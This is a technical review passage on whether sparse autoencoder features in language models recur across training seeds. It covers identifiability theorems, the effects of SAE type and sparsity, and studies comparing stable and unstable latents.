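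The theorem assumes that every set of K atoms occurs together somewhere, at varied strengths. Real language can't strictly satisfy this because some features exclude each other. For example, no word begins with both L and S.

The second theorem, the recovery principle, drops that assumption and allows for reconstruction error. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active. Let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common ones. A dictionary of m latents recovers atom i if

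pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

for a constant C that doesn't depend on m or M. The dictionary must use the right K and have a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. In addition, no atom may always accompany another, and the strengths of the active atoms must vary freely. The proof again intersects the regions spanned by groups of atoms, but it tolerates small errors.

The guarantee covers few atoms. Suppose prevalence falls as 1/i², so that the tenth most common atom is a hundredth as common as the first. T(m) is then roughly proportional to 1/m, and the theorem covers about the √(m/C) most common atoms. With 16,384 latents, that is about 128 atoms if C is 1, and fewer if C is larger. If prevalence falls only as 1/i or more slowly, the theorem guarantees nothing useful.

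SAEs did much better in simulations. Peng and colleagues generated data from 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, with eight active at a time. When the prevalence weight of the i-th atom was proportional to i^−1.6, 94–96% of the latents in each smaller SAE had a match in every larger one, as measured by activation correlation.

Three predictions follow. First, T(m) shrinks as m grows, so any atom that a small SAE is guaranteed to recover must also appear in every larger SAE trained on the same data. Second, SAEs trained on different text should share the atoms that are common in both texts. Third, a large enough SAE should have both broad features and their narrower versions, such as "pet", "cat" and "dog", at once. Peng and colleagues report that all three predictions held for SAEs trained on two text-embedding models.

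The third prediction is the most surprising, because it implies that feature splitting should eventually reverse. Suppose every relevant activation is either pet + cat or pet + dog, with perpendicular directions of equal strength. With one latent, the best direction is 2pet + cat + dog, which fires on every pet and captures 75% of the activations' squared length. With two latents, the best directions are pet + cat and pet + dog. The reconstruction is perfect, but no latent fires on all pets. With three latents, the SAE can represent "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately.

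In this simple version, though, the third latent doesn't help, because two already reconstruct everything with only one active at a time. It helps only if the strengths of "pet" and "cat" vary separately, as the relevant theorem assumes, and if the SAE's k is large enough for both to be active at once. If k is too small, the SAE could keep splitting features however many latents it has.

The first prediction also applies to SAEs of equal size, so it covers two SAEs trained from different seeds. Both should recover the same common atoms. The theory makes no prediction about the remaining latents, so an overlap of 30% and one of 80% are both compatible with it. If two well-trained SAEs had no common core, that would be evidence against the theory. AI tools proved the final versions of the theorems, and the proof checker Lean has verified them, so any weakness is in the assumptions.

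### Four conditions for convergence

Ghosh and colleagues start from the training process. They compare an SAE trained on a full set of activations with one trained on a random fraction of it, and prove that the distances between their encoder directions and between their decoder directions, after the best reordering, both shrink to zero as the data grows. Nothing in the argument depends on the runs having different amounts of data, so it also covers two seeds. It needs four conditions:

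- Both runs have the same objective, including the architecture, the sparsity rule and the distribution of activations.
- With enough data, the loss on the sample approaches the loss on the whole distribution for every possible setting of the weights.
- Training approaches the lowest loss available on its sample.
- Every SAE with the lowest possible loss has the same features, and any SAE with clearly different features has a clearly higher loss.

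Changing the type of SAE changes the training objective, whereas retraining with a new seed does not. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each type has built-in assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, and that these determine which concepts the SAE can detect. A ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE could therefore learn different features, however much data they share.

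The second condition is reasonable for common features but doubtful for rare ones. A feature that fires on one token in ten million appears about 50 times in 500 million tokens and is often absent from a sample of 5 million.

Real training is most likely to violate the last two conditions. SAE losses are not convex, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the lowest loss. The fourth condition is most of what a proof would need to establish. The uniqueness theorems give reasons to expect it to hold in idealized cases, but their assumptions may not hold for language models.

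### Features that always occur together

If two features always appear together in the same proportion, no method can separate them, and an SAE will represent both with one latent. If they always appear together but in varying proportions, the SAE can identify the plane they span but not necessarily the two directions within it.

For example, suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), always with positive coefficients. The directions (0.89, −0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89) can reproduce the same activations, also with positive coefficients and two active latents. A TopK SAE has the same loss with either pair, so which pair it learns may depend on the seed. More data of the same kind would not change this. An L1 penalty would favour the true pair, because its coefficients for (1, 1) sum to 2, compared with about 4.5 for the other pair.

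It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Perfect co-occurrence is probably rare in a large body of text, but the constant in the recovery principle gets worse as features become harder to separate, so strong correlation can impair recovery in a similar way.

### Parents and children

Hierarchies break the assumption in one direction only: "cat" always brings "pet" with it, but "pet" can occur without "cat". Let i be the parent and j the child. Peng and colleagues point out that for any λ ≥ 0,

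zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ)

The right-hand side gives another valid dictionary. The parent's direction stays the same, but its coefficient increases whenever the child is active. The child's direction tilts away from the parent's, and its coefficient is unchanged apart from rescaling. Each latent still fires on the same inputs.

For perpendicular directions of equal length, λ = 1 gives the new child direction a cosine of 0.71 with the original, just above the usual cut-off of 0.7. With λ = 2, the cosine is 0.45 and the match fails, even though the two child latents always fire together. The absorption example in the first section uses the same identity with λ = −1, which is possible only if the child is never stronger than the parent. When child and parent are equally strong, the parent's coefficient is zero and its latent does not fire.

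The theorem for hierarchies therefore guarantees only that an SAE will identify when each feature is active, not the feature's direction. Peng and colleagues' simulations with parent and child features are consistent with this. When latents were matched by activation correlation, at least 92% at every SAE size had matches in all larger SAEs. When they were matched by decoder cosine similarity, only 61.5% did at the smallest size, rising to 91.8% at 2,048 latents. If language models contain many such hierarchies, studies that compare only decoder directions will underestimate how many features recur.

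### Concepts that are not single directions

These theorems all assume that a feature is one direction with a variable strength. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that some concepts are curves or surfaces instead. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, activations for ages, temperatures, days and colours form smooth shapes. Moving an activation along one of these shapes, say from Wednesday to Thursday, changes the model's output gradually.

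An SAE can represent such a shape with a small group of latents that together span the region containing it, or with latents that each cover one part of the shape. Either way, many different sets of latents can work equally well, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the disagreement between seeds.

Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same data perfectly and still have no matching latents. For example, if the data lie on a circle in a plane, three latents 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point with at most two active, and so can the same three latents rotated by 60 degrees. The nearest directions in the two dictionaries have a cosine of only 0.5, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. This example doesn't meet the spark condition, which requires a spark greater than 4 when k = 2, because three directions in a plane have a spark of 3.

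The effect weakens as the number of latents grows. With eight latents spaced evenly around the circle, even the worst rotation leaves each one within 22.5 degrees of a counterpart, a cosine of at least 0.92. They would all count as shared, though the latents in each pair would respond to slightly different parts of the circle. Uneven data could also make the runs agree. Days of the week, for example, occupy only seven points on the circle, so a dictionary with one latent pointing at each would need just one active latent per input.

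Bhalla and colleagues found that, in synthetic data with known shapes, compact groups of latents captured each shape best at about k = 4. At lower k, the SAE spread each shape across unrelated latents, and at higher k it used many redundant ones. They also found that SAEs on real models mix these solutions, so SAEs trained with different seeds could differ considerably.

Peng and colleagues reply that curved shapes don't rule out atoms. If "Wednesday" and "Thursday" were separate atoms with perpendicular directions, and their strengths rose and fell together in the right pattern, the activations would trace a smooth curve. The group also shows that small sets of SAE features can reproduce the shapes formed by dates and colours. A curve is therefore compatible with both accounts, but retraining could at least partly distinguish them. Atoms should return as the same individual latents, whereas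 for a curved concept with no preferred points, only the region the latents span should return.

### Different local minima

Even if the best dictionary is unique, two runs may stop at different dictionaries that are both worse. The recovery principle allows for this to some extent, since it requires only a loss within a constant factor of the best. But that becomes harder to achieve as the dictionary grows. Once the dictionary has room for every atom, the best possible loss is zero, so a run's loss must also be zero. The best loss in the theorem is also taken over all encoders, including ones far more powerful than the single layer in an SAE.

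Comparing the final losses of two runs partly checks whether they reached the best solution. If the losses differ clearly, at least one run did not. If the losses are nearly equal but the dictionaries differ, the runs may have found two equally good solutions or two equally poor ones. In a synthetic test, researchers can compare both dictionaries with the true one, but for dictionaries trained on a language model, they don't know the lowest possible loss.

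## How many features recur when only the dictionary's random seed changes

When two SAEs differ only in their random seed, estimates of what fraction of latents they share range from 30% to more than 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in SAE type, dictionary size and matching rule. One disagreement remains, over whether TopK or ReLU SAEs are more reproducible.

### Nine seeds on Pythia 160M

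Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. (An MLP, or feedforward network, is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately.) Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training data. The SAEs differed only in their starting weights. The two that shared 42% of their latents under the strict rule came from this group.

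They then trained seven more SAEs and compared all 36 pairs among the nine. About 35% of latents had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of finding a match in each new SAE, only about 1% would have none (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Some latents therefore recur far more reliably than others, and a latent missing from a second SAE will probably be missing from a third.

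The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as the number of seeds grew. A power law that levels off above zero fitted the decline much better than one that falls to zero, though nine seeds are too few to say much about where it levels off. The results are already a problem for anyone hoping to list a model's features. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, and 35% of that is about 11,500, so the nine SAEs together contain more than 100,000 latents that appear in only one of them, about three times as many as a single SAE has in total.

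The lowest overlap, 30%, came from SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller models and in smaller SAEs, and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. The Llama result doesn't separate the effects of model size and dictionary size, because both were larger. But adding latents also lowered the overlap when the model was always Pythia 160M, so dictionary size is at least part of the reason.

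Increasing k lowered the overlap, and training for longer raised it. Overlap was nearly constant across Pythia's middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. In GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language model, overlap was higher for SAEs trained on MLP outputs than for SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running vector to which all layers add. This was not true of Pythia.

Two of these trends are evidence against feature absorption as the main cause of the disagreement. Absorption gets worse with smaller k and longer training, but both made the SAEs agree more. Paulo and Belrose also looked for absorption in their SAEs and found none, although their test may not work well on MLP outputs.

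### Ninety-six seeds on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how reliably each individual latent recurs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, k = 64 and 1 billion training tokens. Taking one SAE as the anchor, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to each of the anchor's latents. If latent i finds a match in Xᵢ of them, its estimated reappearance probability is

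p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95

They call a latent stable if this value is at least 0.95, which means it has a match in at least 91 of the other SAEs, and unstable if the value is at most 0.05, which means it has at most four matches.

The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable, recurring in nearly every run, and 10% were unstable, recurring in almost none. For the overall average to be 0.75, the remaining 38% must average about 0.6, so a fair number of latents appear in some runs and not in others. Gerasimov and colleagues, however, describe relatively few latents between the stable and unstable groups.

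More training makes features more stable, but with diminishing returns. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of latents fell quickly at first and then levelled off near 8%. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens removed only about a fifth of the unstable latents. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly.

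*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports similar stability in other models, using only three seeds. It counts a latent as stable if both of the other SAEs contain a match, again at a decoder cosine of 0.7. With k = 64 and 1 billion training tokens, 64% of latents were stable in Pythia 70M and 67% in Pythia 160M. With half as many tokens, 56% were stable in Pythia 410M and 57% in GPT-2.

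This definition is more lenient than the one based on 95 comparisons. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.6 has a 36% chance of matching in both of two other SAEs, but almost no chance of matching in 91 out of 95. By the lenient definition, at least about 64% of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment would be stable. Lim and colleagues found a slightly lower share in GPT-2, 57%, as one would expect after less training.

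Lim and colleagues also checked these decoder matches by running the same text through both SAEs. The median activation correlation was 0.90 between stable latents and their matches, and at most 0.03 between stable latents and their second-best matches. A decoder cosine above 0.7 therefore usually identified a latent that fires on the same tokens.

### The effect of k

All three groups found that TopK SAEs agree less when k is larger. In GPT-2, the share of stable features fell from 62% at k = 32 to 50% at k = 80, while the share of unstable features rose from 5% to 12%. In Pythia 70M, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256.

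Part of the sharp drop at k = 256 came from dead latents, which never fire. They made up 69% of the dictionary, compared with about 1% or less at the smaller values of k. But even among latents that did fire, only about 16% were stable. When Lim and colleagues adjusted the cut-off to the typical similarities in each dictionary, the share of matching latents rose only to 13–15%. The drop seems real, although 256 active latents is not a very sparse description in a space of 512 dimensions.

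A likely reason for the trend is that a larger k gives the SAE more ways to represent the same activation, as in the two-dimensional example from the first section. Gerasimov and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a tighter sparsity limit leaves fewer choices that depend on the seed.

### Reports of higher agreement

Earlier results from GPT-2 suggested more overlap. Leask and colleagues compared ReLU SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a neighbour in the other SAE with a decoder cosine above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose cite this result and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) as finding that more than 90% of latents were shared. But they also note that Braun and colleagues used the mean maximum cosine, so the second paper's figure may be an average similarity rather than a share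 of latents.

Paulo and Belrose suggest that the earlier SAEs agreed more because they had fewer latents and used ReLU instead of TopK. The number of latents is a doubtful explanation for Braun and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, which started with 46,080. About 26,000 remained active in the ReLU SAE they examined most closely, while Paulo and Belrose used 36 latents per dimension, which is about 27,600 for GPT-2. The difference in architecture is a more plausible explanation.

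The training objective can also affect whether features recur. Braun and colleagues trained some SAEs to preserve the model's output without requiring them to reconstruct its activations, and report that these SAEs' features were not robust across seeds.

Song and colleagues reported high agreement for TopK SAEs, with a PW-MCC of 0.82 on Pythia 160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B. The main results come from quite different experiments:

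| Study | Activations | SAE | Training tokens | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP 6 | TopK, 32,768 latents | 8 billion | Share matched on encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | TopK, 16,384 latents | 1 billion | Average share matched on decoder | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, layer 3 | TopK, 8,192 latents | 1 billion | Share matched on decoder in both other SAEs | 64% |
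| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M, layer 8 | TopK, 16,384 latents | 500 million | Average decoder cosine | 0.82 |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 8 | ReLU, 768 to 98,304 latents | 300 million | Share matched on decoder | 94% |

Paulo and Belrose found the least agreement even though they trained for the longest, so training length can't explain their result. They used the strictest matching rule and the largest TopK dictionaries in the table. Nobody has applied all the matching rules to the same SAEs, so it's unclear how much of the gap the rule and the dictionary size each explain.

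The 75% and 94% figures are easier to compare. An average reappearance probability of 0.75 means that 75% of the anchor's latents have a match in another SAE, on average. Leask and colleagues used the same rule and cut-off, also on GPT-2's residual stream, so the difference must come mainly from the SAEs. The most obvious difference between the SAEs is the activation function, TopK or ReLU.

The PW-MCC of 0.82 is an average, but Song and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the share of pairs with a cosine above 0.7. Of their 16,383 matched pairs of TopK latents, 83% had a cosine above 0.58. For the overall average to be 0.82, between 54% and 83% of all pairs must be above 0.7, a range that includes the 75% from GPT-2. Pairs with higher cosines also had more similar descriptions. GPT-4.1 rated the similarity of the descriptions at an average of 8.3 out of 10 for pairs above 0.58, and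 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58.

The difference between a share and an average does not fully explain the gap between the two studies' results, though. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia experiment, at least 42% of latents had the same partner in both matchings. The average cosine was 0.72 for that group and 0.33 for the rest, so the overall average must lie between about 0.49 and 0.72. If those averages are close to the averages for decoder cosines alone, Paulo and Belrose's SAEs agreed less than those Song and colleagues trained.

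Song and colleagues also reported the best case for each SAE type, which was the highest PW-MCC across several sparsity settings. On Pythia 160M, the best k was 20, the smallest value they tried, which fits the finding that agreement falls as k grows.

### TopK or ReLU

Gerasimov and colleagues compared five types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They also measured explained variance, the share of activation variance that the reconstruction captures. HierarchicalTopK is a variant in which one SAE must reconstruct the activations well at several values of k.

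| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
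| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU SAEs were by far the most stable, which is consistent with the 94% that Leask and colleagues found. They also reconstructed the activations less well. The ReLU SAE with 62 active latents captured 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE with 64.

Worse reconstruction can't fully explain the higher agreement, although it could make agreement easier if the SAE left out features that are hard to learn. The ReLU SAE used 91 active latents per token and the TopK SAE used 32 to reach nearly the same explained variance, but 76% of the ReLU latents were stable, compared with 62% of the TopK latents.

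At the same explained variance (0.902), 3.8% of the JumpReLU SAE's latents were unstable, compared with 11.8% of the TopK SAE's, though the JumpReLU SAE used 93 active latents instead of 80. The JumpReLU SAE's stability also hardly changed with the number of active latents.

In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose attributed the disagreement between seeds to the many local minima of the SAE loss. In the ICLR 2026 version, they added that TopK may make the problem worse because it is discontinuous, so a tiny change in the input can switch one latent off and another on. But JumpReLU is also discontinuous, since a latent jumps from zero to its threshold, and it was more stable than TopK in these comparisons. TopK and BatchTopK were almost identical in stability, which led Gerasimov and colleagues to suspect that the instability comes from the fixed limit on the number of active latents, whether it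 applies to each token or to a whole batch.

The L1 penalty may also make ReLU SAEs more consistent across seeds, because it can favour one of two dictionaries that TopK training treats as equal, as in the previous section's example of features that always occur together. This consistency wouldn't show that the features are correct, because if the penalty favours a distorted dictionary, every seed will tend to find the same distortion.

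Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between seeds for ReLU and Gated SAEs than for TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at similar sparsity. Gated SAEs are trained with an L1 penalty, like ReLU SAEs, but compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

Song and colleagues found that features recurred more across seeds with TopK than with Gated or ReLU dictionaries. On Pythia 160M, TopK scored 0.82, Gated 0.74 and ReLU 0.47. On Gemma 2 2B, the scores were 0.79, 0.70 and 0.57. TopK also recovered the true features much better in their synthetic test. However, their results conflict with every direct comparison on GPT-2.

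Dead latents may explain much of the conflict. A latent that never fires stays close to its random starting direction, so it is unlikely to match anything under another seed. Song and colleagues report many dead latents in their ReLU SAEs, and PW-MCC includes them in the average. If half the latents were dead and matched at 0.1, and the other half matched at 0.85, the score would be 0.475, almost exactly what Song and colleagues found for ReLU on Pythia.

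Gerasimov and colleagues added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Only 0.3% of the latents in their sparser ReLU SAE were unstable, so very few can have been dead. The JumpReLU scores also suggest that such training details matter. Song and colleagues report a score of 0.49 on Pythia, where their JumpReLU SAEs had dead latents, and 0.74 on Gemma 2 2B, nearly as high as TopK's.

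The choice of model may also explain the conflicting results, because the evidence in favour of ReLU comes from GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. They also chose settings to maximize PW-MCC for each SAE type, without matching explained variance or the number of active latents. The GPT-2 results are better evidence about live latents because they control for more of these differences. But a dictionary full of dead latents is still less useful, so the low ReLU scores show a practical risk of training such SAEs. Training both types on the same model with few dead latents, and comparing them at equal explained variance, would do much to settle the question.

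### Shared data order

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues gave every SAE the same data in the same order. This isolates the effect of the starting weights, but a researcher who retrains an SAE independently would normally shuffle the data differently and perhaps use different text.

Lim and colleagues think that the shared data order probably makes their SAEs easier to match. This would help explain why the average cosine between a latent and its best match was as high as 0.75 to 0.80 in their four models. Both SAEs take each training step on the same batch, so chance differences between batches push them in the same direction. A rare feature also appears at the same steps in both runs, when the SAEs are at similar stages of training.

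If this is right, the 42% and 75% shares overestimate how much two fully independent runs would agree. None of the three groups tested a different data order, so the size of the effect is unknown. Training one set of SAEs with the same starting weights but different data orders, and another with both changed, would show how much each contributes.

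## What distinguishes the features that recur from those that do not

Latents that recur in nearly every run tend to respond to broader patterns and fire more strongly than latents that almost never recur. They also tend to contribute more to the reconstruction and have closer neighbours in their own dictionary. How often a latent fires is a poor predictor of whether it recurs.

### How often latents fire

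In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents fired on an average of 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%. Stable latents were also more likely to reach high values when they fired. In Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues found that matched pairs of frequent latents had higher and less variable cosine similarities than those of less frequent ones. Both results fit the theory of Peng and colleagues, which guarantees recovery only for the most common features.

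Paulo and Belrose found a less consistent pattern, also in Pythia 160M. They counted how often each latent fired over 10 million tokens and checked how many of eight other SAEs had a counterpart to it. The most frequent latents had counterparts in all eight, and the rarest had none. Between these extremes, many latents with no counterparts fired more often than latents with counterparts in all eight.

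Frequent latents can therefore recur more on average even though frequency is a weak predictor of whether most individual latents recur. Lim and colleagues measured how well frequency alone separates stable latents from unstable ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen stable latent ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one. Frequency scored 0.61 in Pythia 70M, 0.57 in Pythia 160M and 0.49 in GPT-2, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They had excluded latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, so frequency may still help identify the rarest latents as unstable.

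Some latents fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that these latents tend to form pairs with nearly opposite decoder directions, and that each pair reconstructs one direction in the residual stream. Their number settled early in training, which suggests that they reflect a consistent structure in the activations. This might be why the most frequent latents recurred in every one of Paulo and Belrose's runs, although their SAEs used MLP outputs rather than the residual stream.

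Outside language models, a feature's frequency also only loosely predicts whether it recurs. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) compared three SAEs trained on a transformer that models patients' disease histories. Among latents with at least 100 activations, 53.0% recurred in at least two SAEs and 36.8% in all three. Latents found in only one SAE were more often rare, but the groups' activation counts overlapped. Recurrence also varied by type of feature. Of the features that depended only on a patient's other diseases, 58.3% recurred in at least two SAEs, while other context-dependent features recurred less consistently.

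### What latents respond to

Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-32B, describe each latent from examples of text that activated it. The same model then used the description to predict which new passages would activate the latent. The latent's detection score is the share of these predictions that were correct. Perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones.

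The descriptions also differed in content. Among latents with detection scores above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable group and 32.0% of the stable group. Typical unstable latents responded to "Tor" at the start of a word or to surnames beginning with "Hart", while typical stable latents responded to reflexive pronouns or to "no longer" and similar negations. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 correctly classified 88% of a balanced test set of 100 latents as stable or unstable.

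The division is not strict, since one stable latent responded to words starting with L. The difference in wording was also largest for latents that almost never recur. Among latents with a reappearance probability of 5–10%, "substring" and "phrase" were about equally common, at 21% each.

Some descriptions of unstable latents list fragments with little in common, such as words starting with "Rum", "mist" and "of". This suggests that surface patterns recur poorly partly because a language has far more word fragments than an SAE has latents. The SAE has to combine some fragments and ignore others, and many groupings may work about equally well. The trend across layers is consistent with this explanation, since later layers generally depend less on the exact form of the current word. In GPT-2, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. It also fell with depth in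 Gemma 2 2B, but less consistently in Pythia.

Unmatched latents can still have clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose used Llama 3.1 70B to describe every latent in two SAEs and tested each description on 100 passages that activated the latent and 100 that did not. The average detection score was 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5. Latents found in more of the nine SAEs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one also scored well. These are three of the pairs they list, with detection scores in brackets:

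| Cosine | Latent in the first SAE | Its partner in the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations (0.87) | Characters inside longer words, often in other languages (0.56) |
| 0.27 | Definite articles and other words common in legal text (0.91) | Punctuation or short words that join clauses (0.46) |
| 0.97 | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.94) | Adverbs of frequency, such as "often" (0.99) |

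Paulo and Belrose conclude that any single SAE probably misses some interpretable features. The table shows that some clear latents are unmatched, but not how common they are, because Paulo and Belrose picked the low-cosine pairs for the contrast in description quality.

Both unmatched latents in the table respond to legal text, as does the latent for legal citations in the third low-cosine example. The second SAE might lack these features, or it might divide legal text among its latents differently. The table doesn't show which, because it lists only the partner that the matching assigned. These latents depend on the kind of document as well as on the word, so not all unmatched latents are simple detectors of letters and punctuation.

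### Plausible descriptions from untrained networks

A good description is weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. Descriptions of latents from the random copies often predicted the latents' activity about as well as descriptions of latents from the trained models did. The trained models scored higher by a larger margin at the smallest sizes.

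An SAE can learn interpretable latents from a random network because the network still passes on information about its input. If every occurrence of "Tuesday" produces a similar activation, the SAE can learn a latent for "Tuesday", and the latent's description will be correct. In a control experiment, Heap and colleagues removed this consistency by giving each occurrence of a token a new random embedding, and detection scores fell to near chance.

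Heap and colleagues could tell the trained and random models apart by measuring how many different tokens activated each latent. Latents from random models usually responded to one token or a few, at every depth. In trained models, latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The paper therefore claims that average description scores can miss what SAEs learn from a model's training, not that SAEs learn nothing from it.

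Recurrence across seeds distinguishes trained networks from random ones much more clearly than detection scores do. In Gerasimov and colleagues' control with a randomly initialized GPT-2, very few latents were stable across seeds, but many still had high detection scores. The instability may arise because GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and each SAE had only 16,384 latents. If most latents stood for single tokens, each SAE could represent only some of the vocabulary, and little in a random network would favor the same tokens in every SAE.

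*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. Random directions from two seeds would almost never match at a cosine similarity of 0.7, so latents can be highly interpretable without recurring.

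### What happens when latents are removed

To compare how much stable and unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen latents to zero. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable latents' lower activity. At the average frequencies above, this silences about 1.6 times as many activations in the unstable group (4 × 0.18% against 0.44%).

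When Gerasimov and colleagues removed the unstable latents, explained variance barely fell. It fell much more when they removed stable latents, though they removed only a quarter as many. They saw the same pattern in GPT-2's next-token predictions when they put the altered reconstructions back into the model. A typical unstable latent therefore contributes little to either the reconstruction or the prediction.

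But random samples can miss rare exceptions, and some unstable latents can be extremely important. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked latents by how much removing each one raised the model's prediction loss. In GPT-2, only 5.5% of the top 50 had a match in another run, compared with 47% of the whole dictionary. In Qwen2.5 7B and three Pythia models, 4–13% of the top 50 recurred.

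They trace this to massive activations, very large values that some tokens produce along almost the same direction. In the middle of GPT-2, one direction accounts for 97% of the variance. A single latent could reconstruct it, but so could several latents that each point partly along it and cancel out in other directions.

For example, let v be the dominant direction, and let u and w be perpendicular to v and to each other. One SAE might have these two latents:

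0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u

Suppose an SAE represents a direction v with a pair of latents whose sideways components, along u and −u, cancel, so that the latents sum to v. Another SAE might use w instead of u and get the same sum, but no latent in the first SAE would have a cosine above 0.25 with any latent in the second. Removing one latent of a pair leaves as large an error as removing both, because its partner's sideways component no longer cancels, so each latent looks very important by itself.

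Such latents make up only about 1% of each dictionary. When Delisle and Tan excluded latents that were noticeably aligned with the dominant direction, 77.5–96% of the 50 most important remaining latents recurred. In two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, about 90% of the top 50 recurred even without the exclusion. Across whole dictionaries, importance and recurrence had a rank correlation of only 0.11 to 0.19, so importance is only weakly associated with recurrence.

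Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents did little damage in GPT-2, even though it is one of the models most affected by massive activations. Their SAEs captured 89% of the variance, whereas Delisle and Tan's captured 99.6%, mainly because the dominant direction is easy to reconstruct. This suggests that massive activations contributed much less to the variance in Gerasimov and colleagues' data, perhaps because the two groups sampled or normalized activations differently.

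### The same region, different directions

The example with v, u and w shows how two SAEs can represent one direction differently. Gerasimov and colleagues propose that something similar happens over larger regions of activation space. They suggest that many unstable latents belong to a region that every SAE finds but that each represents with its own set of directions.

The simplest such region is a plane. Suppose that all the activations in it lie between the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Two SAEs could learn these decoder directions:

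- SAE A: a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (−0.28, 0.96)
- SAE B: b₁ = (0.6, −0.8) and b₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

The activation (3.3, 2.4) then has two exact reconstructions:

4a₁ + 2.5a₂ = 1.25b₁ + 4.25b₂

Both dictionaries can also reconstruct all the other activations in this range with two latents and no negative coefficients. A's two directions span the same plane as B's, but three of the four cosines between them are 0.6 and the fourth is −0.94, so no latent has a match at 0.7.

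The freedom to choose between A and B depends on the data. An activation along a₂ would need a negative coefficient in B, so training would favour A if such activations were common. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes the general point that any such freedom within a recurring region is only approximate, except for reordering and rescaling latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues give three pieces of evidence from GPT-2 for their account. First, unstable latents occupy fewer dimensions. The researchers measured this by effective rank, which gives less weight to dimensions that few decoder directions extend into. In sets of equal size, the unstable latents had an effective rank of about 500 and the stable ones about 620, out of 768 dimensions.

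Second, the unstable latents from different seeds lie in much the same region. The dimensions that best summarize the unstable latents from one seed summarize those from another seed almost as well as that seed's own best dimensions do. This is more overlap than chance would give, but the region is large, and even a random 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space captures about 65% of the squared length of an average direction. The region of the stable latents must also overlap heavily with that of the unstable ones, so it would help to know how well the stable latents' main dimensions summarize the unstable latents.

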